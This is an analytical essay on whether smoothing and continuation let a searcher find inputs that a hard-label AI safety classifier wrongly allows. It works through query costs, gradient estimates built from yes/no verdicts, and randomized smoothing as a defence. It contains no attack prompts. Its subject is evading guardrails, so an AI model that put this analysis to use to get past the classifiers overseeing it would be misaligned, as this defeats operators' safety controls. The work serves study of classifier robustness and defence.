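# Can smoothing and continuation make any hard-label safety classifier searchable?

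## What does it mean to search a classifier that only says yes or no?

A safety classifier is a model that reads an AI system's input or output and decides whether to block it. Companies add these classifiers to large language models because training a model to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails. For example, the safeguards for Claude described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* should allow college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. Some classifiers, such as the one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), read only the prompt and label it safe or unsafe before the language model sees it. The one in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) labels the prompt and the model's response separately. An operator may then use the verdict to filter the content, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account,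 as OpenAI suggests to developers.

No classifier of this kind is perfect, which raises the question of how hard its mistakes are to find. Most search methods in optimisation follow a slope, but a bare "allowed" or "blocked" doesn't provide one. Two older ideas, smoothing and continuation, might create one. Smoothing averages the verdict over random noise added to the input, and continuation gradually removes that noise. Whether the two together work on every classifier depends partly on mathematics and partly on what trained classifiers are like.

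### From a score to a hard label

A classifier often computes a number before it gives a verdict. The filter tested in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gave each prompt a probability of being harmful and, in the simplest arrangement, blocked everything at 0.5 or above. It would therefore block a prompt at 0.51 and a prompt at 0.99 alike. If the user sees only the verdict, the classifier is hard-label. Its output is f(x) = 1 if it allows the input x and f(x) = 0 if it blocks x. A query is one input submitted and one verdict returned. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes "score-based" attacks, in which the attacker sees the number, from "decision-based" attacks, in which the attacker sees only the label.

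Operators differ in what they reveal. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation service that returns scores for each category of harm alongside its yes-or-no flags. When a classifier interrupts Claude, the developer gets the word "refusal", a policy category and a sentence of explanation, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, and no score. (The category is a little more than one bit, but it gives no hint of how close the input came to passing.)

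The usual reason for withholding scores is security. *Discover AI Model Outputs*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, warns that class scores users do not need may expose a model's weaknesses. A simple theorem in Hwang and Seok's *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) also supports the practice. A searcher who gets detailed labels can always ignore the detail, so yes-or-no answers can never make the search shorter. How much longer they make it depends on the problem. Hwang and Seok study a defender who inspects a classifier for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that forces a chosen output, and who knows that the classifier is one of H possibilities, each with a different trigger. With yes-or-no answers, each query tests a single candidate, and the worst case takes H − 1 queries. With five labels, one version of the problem takes only log₂(2H/3) queries. For H = 786,432, that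 is 19 queries instead of 786,431. In a second version, which returns each label equally often, the defender still needs H/3 − 1 queries with five labels, because detail helps only when the answers split the remaining possibilities well.

Hiding the score is a weak defence on its own, though. *Input threats*, guidance from the security non-profit OWASP, acknowledges that an attacker can still estimate confidence by submitting small variations of an input and watching whether the outcome changes. Smoothing does this systematically.

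### A step has no slope

Suppose inputs are single numbers and the harm score is 1/(1 + e^(x−3)), which is close to 1 far to the left, 0.5 at x = 3, and close to 0 far to the right. The score is 0.881 at x = 1 and 0.870 at x = 1.1. The drop is small, but a search can use it to choose a direction, and if it keeps moving right it will get past the threshold.

With the score hidden, the classifier returns only a verdict, which is 0 up to x = 3 and 1 beyond it. The verdict is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 1.1, so the difference is 0, and a smaller step gives 0 again. The slope is zero everywhere except at x = 3, where the function jumps and has no slope. A gradient method started at x = 1 therefore never moves. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) described the same obstacle for image classifiers, where replacing scores with labels turns a continuous objective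 into a step function, and finite differences fail because small changes to the input don't change the label.

A hard label still carries information. On this line, one query at x = 9 returns "allowed", and halving the gap between 1 and 9 ten times locates the boundary to within 0.008. Halving works so well here because a line has only two directions and this one has a single boundary. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the same method finds one boundary point along one line but doesn't indicate which line to try next.

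### Allowed, and wrongly allowed

The accepted region is the set of all inputs the classifier allows, here everything above 3. Suppose a perfect judge would allow only inputs above 5. The target set is then the set of inputs the classifier wrongly allows, those above 3 and up to 5. An input at 7 is in the accepted region but not in the target set, because the classifier is right to allow it. Similarly, someone who rewrites a dangerous question until it is about baking bread has changed the result from "blocked" to "allowed" without exposing a fault in the classifier.

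Research papers have not always distinguished changing a classifier's verdict from causing an error. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted definitions of a successful attack by what they compare with the verdict on the altered input: the verdict on the original input, the correct answer for the original input, or the correct answer for the altered input. Suppose a picture of a 1 is altered until it really is a 7, and the classifier labels both pictures correctly. The first two definitions count this as a success. Only the third, which they call the error-region definition, rejects it. The three agree when the original verdict was correct and the change is too small to alter the correct answer, as with two pictures that look identical to a person. A search that begins with heavy noise and ranges widely may alter the correct answer, so the definitions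 can disagree.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the third definition is hard to apply in practice because the altered inputs are usually unlabelled, so nobody can measure the error. For a safety classifier, this means that queries can reveal the accepted region but not the target set. If the perfect judge's line moved from 5 to 3, the target set would be empty, but the classifier's verdicts would stay the same, so no number of queries could distinguish the two cases. The searcher therefore needs a person or another model to recognise mistakes.

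### Adding noise and taking it away

Smoothing measures how often noisy copies of an input pass, rather than whether the input itself passes. In the earlier example, if we add random noise with a standard deviation of 2 (the noise scale, written σ) to x = 1, about 16 in 100 copies land beyond the boundary. From x = 1.5, about 23 in 100 do. This pass rate, the smoothed verdict, rises gradually instead of jumping at the boundary, so the searcher can estimate its slope by counting. *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses similar averaging to build smooth approximations of functions with kinks. The searcher has to average the verdicts before estimating a slope. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), a robotics paper, shows that averaging the slopes of a step function gives zero, because practically every noisy copy lands where the function is flat, and *Gaussian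 Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) makes the same point about stepped training objectives. Defenders also use averaging. NIST lists randomized smoothing, which returns the most common prediction over noisy copies, among the few defences that have held up.

Continuation deals with the choice of noise scale. With σ = 0.2, the boundary is ten noise scales away from x = 1, so in practice no noisy copy crosses it. Heavy noise reaches further, but it also blurs a narrow target set together with its surroundings. The searcher therefore starts with heavy noise, finds the best point of the blurred problem, lowers the noise a little, starts again from that point, and repeats until no noise is left. The solution traces a curve called the continuation path. This method can fail even in the toy example, where the smoothed verdict rises all the way to the right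 at every noise scale. A search that simply maximises it moves through the target set and on to inputs that should pass. To stop between 3 and 5, the search needs information about where harmful inputs end.

### Three tests

A classifier is searchable when an adaptive search can reach the target set within a feasible number of queries. Three tests determine whether a search by smoothing and continuation can do this.

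1. Slope: does the smoothed verdict change enough from place to place for the searcher to measure it?
2. Destination: does the continuation path end in the target set?
3. Cost: can the searcher afford the queries?

The first test requires a slope large enough to measure. Noise with a bell-shaped distribution can move a copy anywhere, so the smoothed verdict is almost never exactly flat. But detecting a difference of one part in a billion between neighbouring points would take more noisy copies than anyone could realistically query, while telling 16 per cent from 23 per cent takes a few hundred queries at each point.

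How many queries are practical depends on the operator. In an OWASP example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about a week at one a minute. OWASP estimates that evading a model the attacker knows nothing about takes thousands of queries, while NIST says recent label-only methods typically need under 1,000. Neither figure is specific to safeguards on language models, so neither should be applied to them without evidence.

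A classifier that passes all three tests is searchable. If it fails one, this method won't work, but another method may still succeed, as halving did on the line.

### A mistake can exist and be out of reach

Much of the theory of adversarial inputs concerns whether errors exist near ordinary inputs. Diochnos and colleagues proved one such result for inputs that are strings of n bits, all equally likely. If a classifier has an error rate of 1 per cent on strings of 10,000 bits, changing about 117 bits is enough to turn half of all inputs into ones the classifier gets wrong. The proof is geometric. Even the most compact set containing 1 per cent of all strings has so many neighbours, and neighbours of neighbours, that most strings are only a modest number of changes away from it.

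The theorem doesn't show how to reach an error. It also doesn't cover images or text, whose distributions are far from uniform, and it counts both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed inputs as errors. A classifier whose errors were all false alarms would satisfy the theorem, but it would have no wrongly allowed inputs for a search to find.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, define query complexity as the smallest number of yes-or-no queries a searcher needs to do at least half the damage that full knowledge of the classifier would allow. The searcher has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct answers and the learning algorithm, but has not seen the training examples. In one of their examples, the data lie on two parallel lines, and the classifier copies the label of the nearest training example. The classifier makes errors, but their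 positions depend on which training examples happen to lie nearby, so querying one stretch of the lines gives no information about distant stretches. The number of queries needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

Classifiers in service almost certainly make errors. On OpenAI's test data, its moderation model scored between 0.637 (threatening harassment) and 0.950 (sexual content) on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. Below 1, no threshold can catch everything harmful without also blocking something harmless. It is much less clear how easily the errors can be found. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's newer system, reports over 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, and Anthropic counts one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the target set is not empty and that people had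 trouble reaching it, but weak evidence about smoothing, because a person trying out ideas and an algorithm averaging verdicts may fail in quite different places.

### The trouble with "any"

The claim that every classifier is searchable is worth arguing about only if it means that one method, fixed in advance, works on all of them. Otherwise it is trivially true, because for each classifier with a mistake, some search happens to begin with that mistake and succeeds on its first query. Głuch and Urbanke withhold the training examples from their searcher for this reason. If the learning algorithm is deterministic, a searcher with those examples could reconstruct the classifier and would need no queries.

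Smoothing and continuation cannot make every hard-label classifier searchable. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 bits, half of which should be blocked, and the classifier judges all of them correctly except one harmful string, picked at random, which it allows. The correct verdicts give no clue to where the exception is. A trillion queries would have a chance of less than two in a quintillion of finding it, however the searcher averaged the answers.

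But nobody trains a classifier like that. Mistakes in trained classifiers presumably come from gaps in the training data and from kinds of input the model handles badly, and mistakes with a common cause tend to occur in groups. The weaknesses Anthropic found in its first system, for example, fell into two broad categories. The counterexample shows that smoothing and continuation can't make every hard-label safety classifier searchable. It leaves open the more useful questions of how a lone random mistake differs from the mistakes real classifiers make, and whether an operator can deliberately build a classifier whose only mistakes are isolated and random.

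## How does averaging over noise turn a yes-or-no verdict into a slope?

In the one-number example, moving from x = 1 to x = 1.5 raised the share of noisy copies that pass from about 16% to about 23%, although the classifier blocks both points. Real inputs have many more numbers. An image, for instance, is a list of n brightness values, and a searcher has to find the combination of changes that raises the pass rate fastest. The gradient, which consists of the pass rate's slope with respect to each value, gives that combination.

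Let u be a list of n independent random numbers with the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The smoothed verdict is

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σu)],

where E stands for the average over u. This is the same pass rate as before, now for inputs of any length. Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster (2024), in *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)*, point out that smoothing of this kind obeys the equation for the spread of heat. If the accepted region starts at temperature 1 and everything else at 0, the sharp edge between them blurs as time passes, and more noise corresponds to more time. Points far from the edge warm up as well, but at first by amounts too small for any thermometer.

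### A gradient made of verdicts

The smoothed verdict has a slope even though f jumps, because moving x leaves f alone and changes only where the noisy copies land. Write y = x + σu for a noisy copy. Its probability density is a bump centred on x, proportional to exp(−|y − x|²/2σ²), and f_σ(x) is the integral of f(y) times that bump. Differentiating the bump with respect to x multiplies it by (y − x)/σ², which is u/σ. Therefore

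∇f_σ(x) = (1/σ) E[f(x + σu) u].

The formula contains no derivative of f, so a searcher can estimate the right-hand side by submitting noisy copies, multiplying each u by the verdict it received, averaging, and dividing by σ. Only allowed copies contribute, each adding its own u, so the gradient points from x towards their average position. In the one-number example, with σ = 2, the formula gives a slope of 0.121 at x = 1. This is a little below the average slope of 0.136 between 1 and 1.5 because the pass rate climbs faster near the boundary.

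*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identifies this formula as Stein's lemma and notes that it holds for hard classifiers. The same idea is common in machine learning under the name "score-function gradient". According to *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026), the sampled version is correct on average but can vary a great deal from one sample to the next.

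*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves that a hard label smoothed with Gaussian noise has derivatives of every order, so a slope always exists. It also proves that the derivatives at a single point determine the smoothed label's value everywhere. In principle, a searcher with perfect measurements around one blocked input could work out the smoothed verdict across the whole input space. But a finite number of queries gives only an estimate of the slope, so the slope's usefulness depends on how large it is compared with the error in that estimate.

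### The steepest possible slope

The slope along a unit vector v is (1/σ) E[f(x + σu)(u·v)], where u·v, the amount by which the noise moves the input along v, is a standard Gaussian variable. Because f is either 0 or 1, the expectation averages u·v over all noise draws but counts it as zero wherever f is 0. This average is largest when f is 1 for every positive value of u·v and 0 for every negative one, which happens when a flat boundary runs through x at right angles to v. The average is then 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, so the gradient of a smoothed yes-or-no verdict is never longer than about 0.4/σ.

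Salman and colleagues give a sharper limit on the gradient's length when the pass rate p is known. The length is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(a) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number falls below a. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no other shape of accepted region gives a steeper slope at the same pass rate.

Other shapes can do far worse. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, describe a "sandwich", in which x lies midway between two regions of the opposite class. If accepted regions begin at distance σ on either side of a blocked x, 32 per cent of noisy copies pass, yet the contributions from the two sides cancel and the gradient is zero. (Here a small step sideways breaks the tie and brings the slope back.)

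### What a gradient costs

In the favourable case, the classifier blocks x and allows everything beyond a flat surface at distance d. Noise parallel to the surface never changes the verdict, so a noisy copy of x passes exactly when it moves more than d towards the surface. The smoothed verdict is therefore Φ(−d/σ) and its slope is φ(d/σ)/σ, however many dimensions there are.

The sampling error grows with the number of dimensions, n. Each allowed copy contributes a vector u/σ, whose length is about √n/σ. With n = 10,000 that is 100/σ, at least 250 times as long as the gradient the searcher wants to measure, and nearly all of it is perpendicular to that gradient. The perpendicular parts cancel only as the number of copies grows. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) uses a similar estimate inside a continuation method, and likewise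 bounds the length of a single sample by the dimension divided by the radius of the noise.

To see how fast they cancel, let p be the pass rate and N the number of queries. A share p of the queries each contributes a squared length of about n/σ², so averaging N of them leaves a squared error of about np/(Nσ²). The squared length of the true gradient is φ(d/σ)²/σ². The two are equal when

N = n·p/φ(d/σ)².

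At that point the error is as long as the gradient and, in many dimensions, almost perpendicular to it, so the estimate points about 45 degrees away from the best direction. This accuracy is a reasonable minimum for a usable gradient. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly stricter standard condition, which requires the error to be shorter than the gradient by some fixed factor. Halving the error takes four times as many queries.

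| d/σ | Chance that a noisy copy passes | Queries for one gradient | The same with n = 10,000 | Length of the noise with n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 2.7n | 27,000 | 100d |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 69n | 690,000 | 33d |
| 5 | 2.9 in 10 million | 130,000n | 1.3 billion | 20d |

With n = 10,000, the searcher needs about 27,000 queries at d/σ = 1 and 1.3 billion at d/σ = 5. At one query a minute, the rate in OWASP's example, these take 19 days and nearly 2,500 years. Almost all of the longer search is spent waiting for allowed copies, which are extremely rare at that distance. The searcher needs only about 370 of them, compared with 4,300 at d/σ = 1, because a copy that crosses a distant boundary has moved a long way in the right direction and so carries more information about that direction. Adding noise stops helping once σ is somewhat larger than d. The number of queries reaches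 its minimum of about 2.5n near d/σ = 0.6, then rises slowly as more noise is added.

### Cheaper estimates

Standard ways to reduce the variance of such estimates do little here. *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (2024) describes subtracting the value at x from the value at each noisy copy, but when the classifier blocks x, the value at x is 0 and the subtraction changes nothing. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) lists querying in opposite pairs, x + σu and x − σu. For a flat boundary, each pair has half the variance of a single query but uses two queries, so reaching a given accuracy takes the same number of queries. Subtracting the pass rate p saves only a fraction p of the queries, which is 16 per cent in the top row of the table and almost nothing in the others.

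A searcher could instead accept a poor estimate and take many small steps. Berahas and colleagues studied this approach for ordinary smooth functions and found that, in n dimensions, a method that uses two function values per step needs steps about n times smaller, and so about n times as many. They conclude that random directions have no advantage over measuring the slope along each coordinate in turn. Measuring along coordinates doesn't work with raw verdicts, because a yes-or-no function has no slope to measure. Researchers are still trying to reduce the dependence on dimension, and *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) is one attempt.

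Results from 2019 and 2020 fit the arithmetic. When Salman and colleagues used the verdict-only estimate to attack smoothed image classifiers, they found it quite weak and guessed that its variance was too high. Images in CIFAR-10, one of their two datasets, consist of 3,072 numbers, so even the top row of the table implies about 8,300 noisy copies per gradient. Salman and colleagues used at most 128. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that a high-confidence estimate of the gradient would take 10 billion samples for CIFAR images and nearly a trillion for the larger images of ImageNet. A search needs fewer, because it only needs a direction that leads roughly uphill, while a mathematical guarantee requires firm limits on the whole vector. Mohapatra and colleagues also found a way to estimate the gradient's length alone with far fewer samples, a number Levine and colleagues put at about √n,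 but the length doesn't tell a searcher which direction to move in.

### Noise that reaches the boundary goes far past it

The table makes heavy noise look favourable, except in its last column. The total length of the noise is about σ√n, because it is the square root of the sum of n squared independent movements, each of typical size σ. With n = 10,000 and σ = d, the noisy copies lie about 100 times as far from x as the boundary does.

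This does no harm if the boundary is perfectly flat. But if the boundary bends anywhere within that distance, the gradient reflects the shape of the accepted region far from x, which may have little to do with its shape nearby. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that in high dimensions Gaussian noise puts almost no copies close to x, and that the distribution of moderately noisy photographs hardly overlaps with that of natural ones. A classifier trained on clean inputs has therefore not learned to classify the copies the searcher submits. In one ImageNet comparison in *Black-box Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a majority vote over noisy copies gave the right label for 12 per cent of images with an ordinary network, and for 56 per cent when a separately trained denoiser cleaned each copy first.

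Lighter noise avoids this, but its copies almost never reach the boundary. To keep the copies within distance d of x, the searcher would have to set σ = d/100, and the chance of a copy crossing the boundary would then be about 1 in 10²¹⁷⁴. No single noise scale both stays local and produces a measurable slope from far away. Continuation lowers σ as the search gets closer, which keeps d/σ moderate if the path does approach the boundary.

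At σ = d, roughly one noisy copy in six passes, so a searcher who wanted any allowed input could stop after about six queries. But that input would lie about 100d from x, and the more an input changes, the more likely it is that the classifier is right to allow it. Using more queries to estimate a gradient lets the searcher find an allowed input closer to x. With 270 queries, the estimated gradient is nearly all error, but a searcher who follows it still reaches a flat boundary about 10d from x. With 27,000 queries, that distance falls to about 1.4d. How much the shorter distance matters depends on how quickly a harmful input stops being harmful as it changes.

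### The same average as a defence

Defenders have another use for the smoothed verdict. An operator who adopts randomized smoothing, and so returns the majority verdict over noisy copies, has in effect built a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, which allows x when f_σ(x) is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the original classifier blocks noisy copies of x with probability q, and q is above one half, then the smoothed classifier blocks every input within distance

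σΦ⁻¹(q)

of x. The theorem places no conditions on the original classifier.

Salman, Yang and colleagues use the limit on the slope to prove a minimum distance from x to the smoothed classifier's boundary. They replace the pass rate p with Φ⁻¹(p), which stretches out the rates near 0 and 1. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is the slope of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The slope of p is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, so Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. It equals −Φ⁻¹(q) at x and 0 at the boundary, where half the copies pass, so the boundary is at least σΦ⁻¹(q) away from x.

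In the one-number example, the classifier blocks 84.1 per cent of the noisy copies of x = 1 when σ = 2. Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1, so the guaranteed distance is 2, which ends exactly at the boundary at x = 3. Cohen and colleagues show that this always happens with a flat boundary and that no larger guarantee is possible from q alone. A flat boundary gives a search its steepest slope and also puts the smoothed classifier's boundary as close as the theorem permits. A pass rate of 0.00135 gives the searcher a direction, although estimating it takes many queries. The same pass rate proves that no input within 3σ would have most of its noisy copies pass.

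Certifying that distance takes the operator many model runs, because it means ruling out the same rare events that the searcher is waiting for. Even if every noisy copy gets the same verdict, 1,000 copies guarantee only about 2.5σ at 99.9 per cent confidence, and Cohen and colleagues say 4σ needs around 100,000. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images by Cohen and colleagues' method would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Early stopping has since reduced the number of runs, but *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still lists sampling, at hundreds or thousands of runs per input, as the method's main limitation. Returning a majority verdict without a certificate is much faster, and Cohen and colleagues did it with 100 copies in 0.15 seconds per image.

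### Who is doing the smoothing

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it matters whether the operator has deployed one. Suppose an ordinary classifier blocks every number except those in a narrow gap, 0.02σ wide, that begins 0.1σ from x. Fewer than 1 noisy copy in 100 lands in the gap, so the theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier blocks everything within about 2.4σ of x. If the operator takes a majority vote over noisy copies, the gap disappears because the pass rate never comes near one half. If the operator deploys the ordinary classifier and a searcher does the averaging from outside, the gap remains open at 0.1σ, even though the searcher's calculation proves that a majority vote would block everything nearby.

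An outsider who can only query a classifier can also use smoothing to protect it. Salman, Sun and colleagues did this for four commercial image-recognition services by adding a denoiser and a majority vote. More recently, *Double Down on Defense* (2026) took the operator's side and applied the certificate to a detector that recognises images by a compact fingerprint and must resist evasion.

Voting can also create mistakes. Suppose a classifier correctly blocks a strip one unit wide and allows everything around it. With σ = 2, only 20 per cent of the noisy copies of an input at the centre of the strip stay inside it, so the majority vote wrongly allows that input. Mohapatra and colleagues warn that a prediction can be highly robust and consistently wrong, because the guarantee covers only stability. For a safety classifier, the operator would have to check that the vote still blocks narrow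 categories of harm.

The vote mostly removes small mistakes surrounded by correct verdicts, which are the hardest for a searcher to find by smoothing from outside because few noisy copies reach them. It leaves broad mistakes in place. Cohen and colleagues show that if the boundary is flat, the smoothed classifier is identical to the original, so the searcher is still the same distance from the boundary and can estimate the same slope from the operator's verdicts. When the smoothed classifier blocks an input by a clear majority, it also blocks every input within a proven distance, but the mistakes beyond that distance tend to be the large ones that a smoothed search is best at finding.

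## When does gradually removing the noise lead to an accepted input?

A measurable slope gives a searcher a direction at one noise scale, and continuation is a rule for moving from that scale to the next. Hazan and colleagues trace it to Andrew Blake and Andrew Zisserman, whose 1987 book *Visual Reconstruction* called it "graduated non-convexity". Blake and Zisserman wanted to fit surfaces to images while allowing breaks at the edges of objects, a problem with many poor solutions where a search can get stuck. They first solved an approximation that had a single solution, then changed it in stages into the original problem. Others later used Gaussian smoothing to create the simpler problem, including Zhijun Wu, who applied it to the shapes of molecules in 1996.

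Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, set out the general algorithm behind the procedure in the one-number example. They minimise a function, whereas the searcher here wants a high pass rate, but turning the function upside down converts one problem into the other. Only the first stage, with the heaviest noise, searches the whole input space for the highest point of the smoothed verdict. Each later stage lowers the noise and climbs from the previous point to a nearby peak, so a great deal depends on where the path begins. For a hard-label classifier with a bounded accepted region, a short calculation gives the answer. When σ is much larger than the region, the bell curve exp(−|y − x|²/2σ²) is close to 1 − |y − x|²/2σ² for every accepted input y. The pass rate is then highest where the average squared distance from x to the accepted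 inputs is smallest, which is at their average position. Each part of the accepted region pulls on the starting point in proportion to its volume. (If the region has no limit, like "everything above 3", there may be no peak at all, and the search keeps going.)

### Where a path can break

At a peak the slope is zero, and as σ changes the peak has to move to keep it zero. In one dimension, with primes for derivatives in x, it moves at the rate

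dx/dσ = −(∂f′_σ/∂σ) / f″_σ.

This formula fails if the curvature f″_σ reaches zero. In many dimensions, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) replaces f″_σ. Mobahi and Fisher note that a continuous path is guaranteed to exist if the Hessian is non-singular (its determinant is not zero) at every point along the way. They then assume that the path exists for the rest of their analysis.

Gradually removing the noise can lead to a blocked input. Suppose a symmetrical classifier allows the intervals [−5, −3] and [3, 5] and blocks everything else. Under heavy noise, the smoothed verdict has one peak, at 0. The curvature there reaches zero at σ ≈ 3.96, and below that the peak splits into two, which move towards −4 and 4. The slope at 0 remains zero throughout, so one continuous curve of zero-slope points stays at the input 0 as σ falls to zero, and the classifier blocks that input. A real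 search would avoid this outcome because sampling error would push it away from 0, but the interval it reached would depend on chance.

If the path does follow a peak all the way, it can't end deep inside the blocked region. Mobahi and Fisher use the heat equation, which for this kind of smoothing says that

∂f_σ/∂σ = σΔf_σ,

where Δ adds up the second derivatives in all directions. At a peak this sum is zero or negative, so less noise means a higher or equal pass rate. The movement of the peak adds nothing to the change, because the slope there is zero. If 30 per cent of noisy copies pass at the start of the path, then at least 30 per cent pass at every later point. An input surrounded only by blocked inputs would have a pass rate close to zero once the noise was small. So the path ends either at an accepted input or on the edge of the accepted region.

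Norkin, Pichler and Kozyriev (2023), in *Constrained Global Optimization by Smoothing*, give a related result for functions with jumps. As the noise shrinks, the best points of the smoothed function approach best points of the original, even though the smoothed function does not converge uniformly around a jump, provided that the original is "strongly lower semicontinuous". For a classifier, this means that the accepted region includes its boundary and that every accepted input lies next to a solid patch of accepted inputs. A single accepted input surrounded by blocked ones doesn't qualify, and averaging would not reveal it. Li, Wu and Zhang (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Viewpoint of Graduated Optimization*, prove a similar convergence for continuous functions but don't say how fast it happens. Both results concern the best point over the whole space at each noise scale,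 and a search that climbs from its previous position may fail to follow that point.

Continuation can therefore reach an accepted input under fairly mild conditions. This is a modest result, since a searcher can often find one with much less effort by submitting noisy copies until the classifier accepts one. Reaching an accepted input that the classifier should have blocked is harder.

### A wide harmless interval and a narrow target

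Suppose the classifier accepts only inputs in two intervals, [−6, −2] and [3, 3.2]. Every input in the first is harmless and every input in the second is harmful, so the second is the target set. The mean of all accepted inputs is −3.66, and the path starts close to it if the noise is heavy enough. The table tracks the path's peak and any separate peak belonging to the target.

| σ | Peak on the path | Pass rate there | Target's own peak | Pass rate there |
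|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.86 | 0.32 | none | – |
| 2 | −4.00 | 0.68 | none | – |
| 1.5 | −4.00 | 0.82 | 3.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −4.00 | 0.95 | 3.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | −4.00 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 0.68 |

The path exists, its pass rate rises steadily, and it ends at an accepted input, but in the wrong interval. At σ = 5, the target only shifts the peak slightly to the right. When σ falls below about 1.75, a second peak appears near x = 2.5, where the curvature is zero, and moves into the target as the noise decreases. By then the search is at x = −4, and a method that only climbs will not cross the long descent between there and the new peak.

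Li and colleagues describe Wu's earlier theorem that, under suitable conditions, any zero-slope point of the original function is connected to a continuous curve of zero-slope points in the smoothed versions. Such a curve leads to the target here, but it starts at σ ≈ 1.75 and doesn't connect to the path from heavy noise.

Norkin and colleagues say smoothing is appealing because it removes small, shallow minima and leaves deep ones largely unchanged. A hard-label classifier gives every accepted input the same value, 1, so none of its mistakes is deeper than another. Only size and position determine which accepted region the search reaches, and the effect of size grows quickly with dimension. In 100 dimensions, a region half as wide as another in every direction has about 1/10³⁰ of its volume.

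People often use continuation to erase narrow features. In 2014, Hazan and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and found that ordinary training stalled in a narrow valley. Heavy smoothing removed the valley and let training continue. In the two-interval example, however, the searcher is looking for the narrow feature.

Starting with less noise can give a better result. A search that begins at the blocked input x = 2 with σ = 5 ends up in the harmless interval. With σ = 1, it climbs to the target, as does any search that starts to the right of about 0.7. But this works only because the starting point is already close to the target. Starting with less noise makes it harder to detect distant regions, which was the reason for starting with heavy noise.

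Knowing a region where every input is harmful would also help, because the search could be restricted to it. Norkin and colleagues restrict a search by adding a penalty that grows with distance from the permitted region. Suppose the searcher knows that every input from 0 to 6 is harmful and searches only that range. This excludes the wide interval, so at every noise scale the best point lies between 3 and 3.1, inside the target. The searcher has to get this information from somewhere other than the classifier. Norkin and colleagues' simplest penalties also require the permitted region to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nobody has shown that harmful inputs form such a region.

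### What the guarantees require

Mobahi and Fisher go beyond the existence of a path and bound the value at its end. In their minimisation form, the bound is

final value ≤ w₁ × starting value + w₂√α,

where w₁ and w₂ do not depend on the function. The remaining quantity, α, is the "optimization complexity". To compute it, they split the function into waves of different frequencies ω and add up their squared sizes, giving each a weight that grows like exp(ε²|ω|²/2), where ε is a positive number chosen for the analysis. A function with a lot of fine detail has a high complexity and a poor bound.

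With ε = 1, a wave of frequency 2 gets a weight of about 7 and a wave of frequency 5 gets a weight of about 270,000. A sharp edge contains waves of every frequency, and their squared size falls only like 1/ω², too slowly to offset these weights. For a hard-label classifier without noise, α is therefore infinite and the bound gives no information. While some noise remains, α is finite, but it grows without limit as the noise goes to zero.

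This failure isn't strong evidence against continuation, because the test is very strict. α would still be infinite for the unsmoothed function even if the two edges of an accepted interval were smooth logistic curves instead of jumps. Hazan and colleagues also criticize the bound because, even when it is finite, it guarantees only a fixed precision that depends on the function, and more computation doesn't improve it.

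Hazan and colleagues' own theorem guarantees convergence to the best value, to any desired precision, for functions that satisfy two conditions. They average over a ball of radius δ instead of Gaussian noise, and halve δ at each stage. Their conditions, for every δ, are:

- **Closeness:** for every minimiser at radius δ, there is a minimiser at radius δ/2 no more than δ/2 away.
- **Convexity:** within 3δ of the minimiser, the smoothed function is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola with a fixed curvature m.

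(Such functions are called "σ-nice", with σ in place of m.) For example, when δ = 1, the algorithm first gets within 0.25 of the minimiser. The next minimiser is at most 0.5 from this one, so it lies within 0.75 of the current position. At the next stage, δ is 0.5 and the convex zone has a radius of 1.5, enough to contain the whole ball of radius 0.75 that the algorithm searches. The search therefore never leaves the convex zone, where moving downhill leads to the minimiser.

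If the searcher can query gradients, it needs about 1/(m²ε²) queries to get within ε of the best value, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each query returns only a value, it needs about n²/(m²ε⁴), where n is the number of dimensions. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of queries by 4 with gradients and by 16 with only values.

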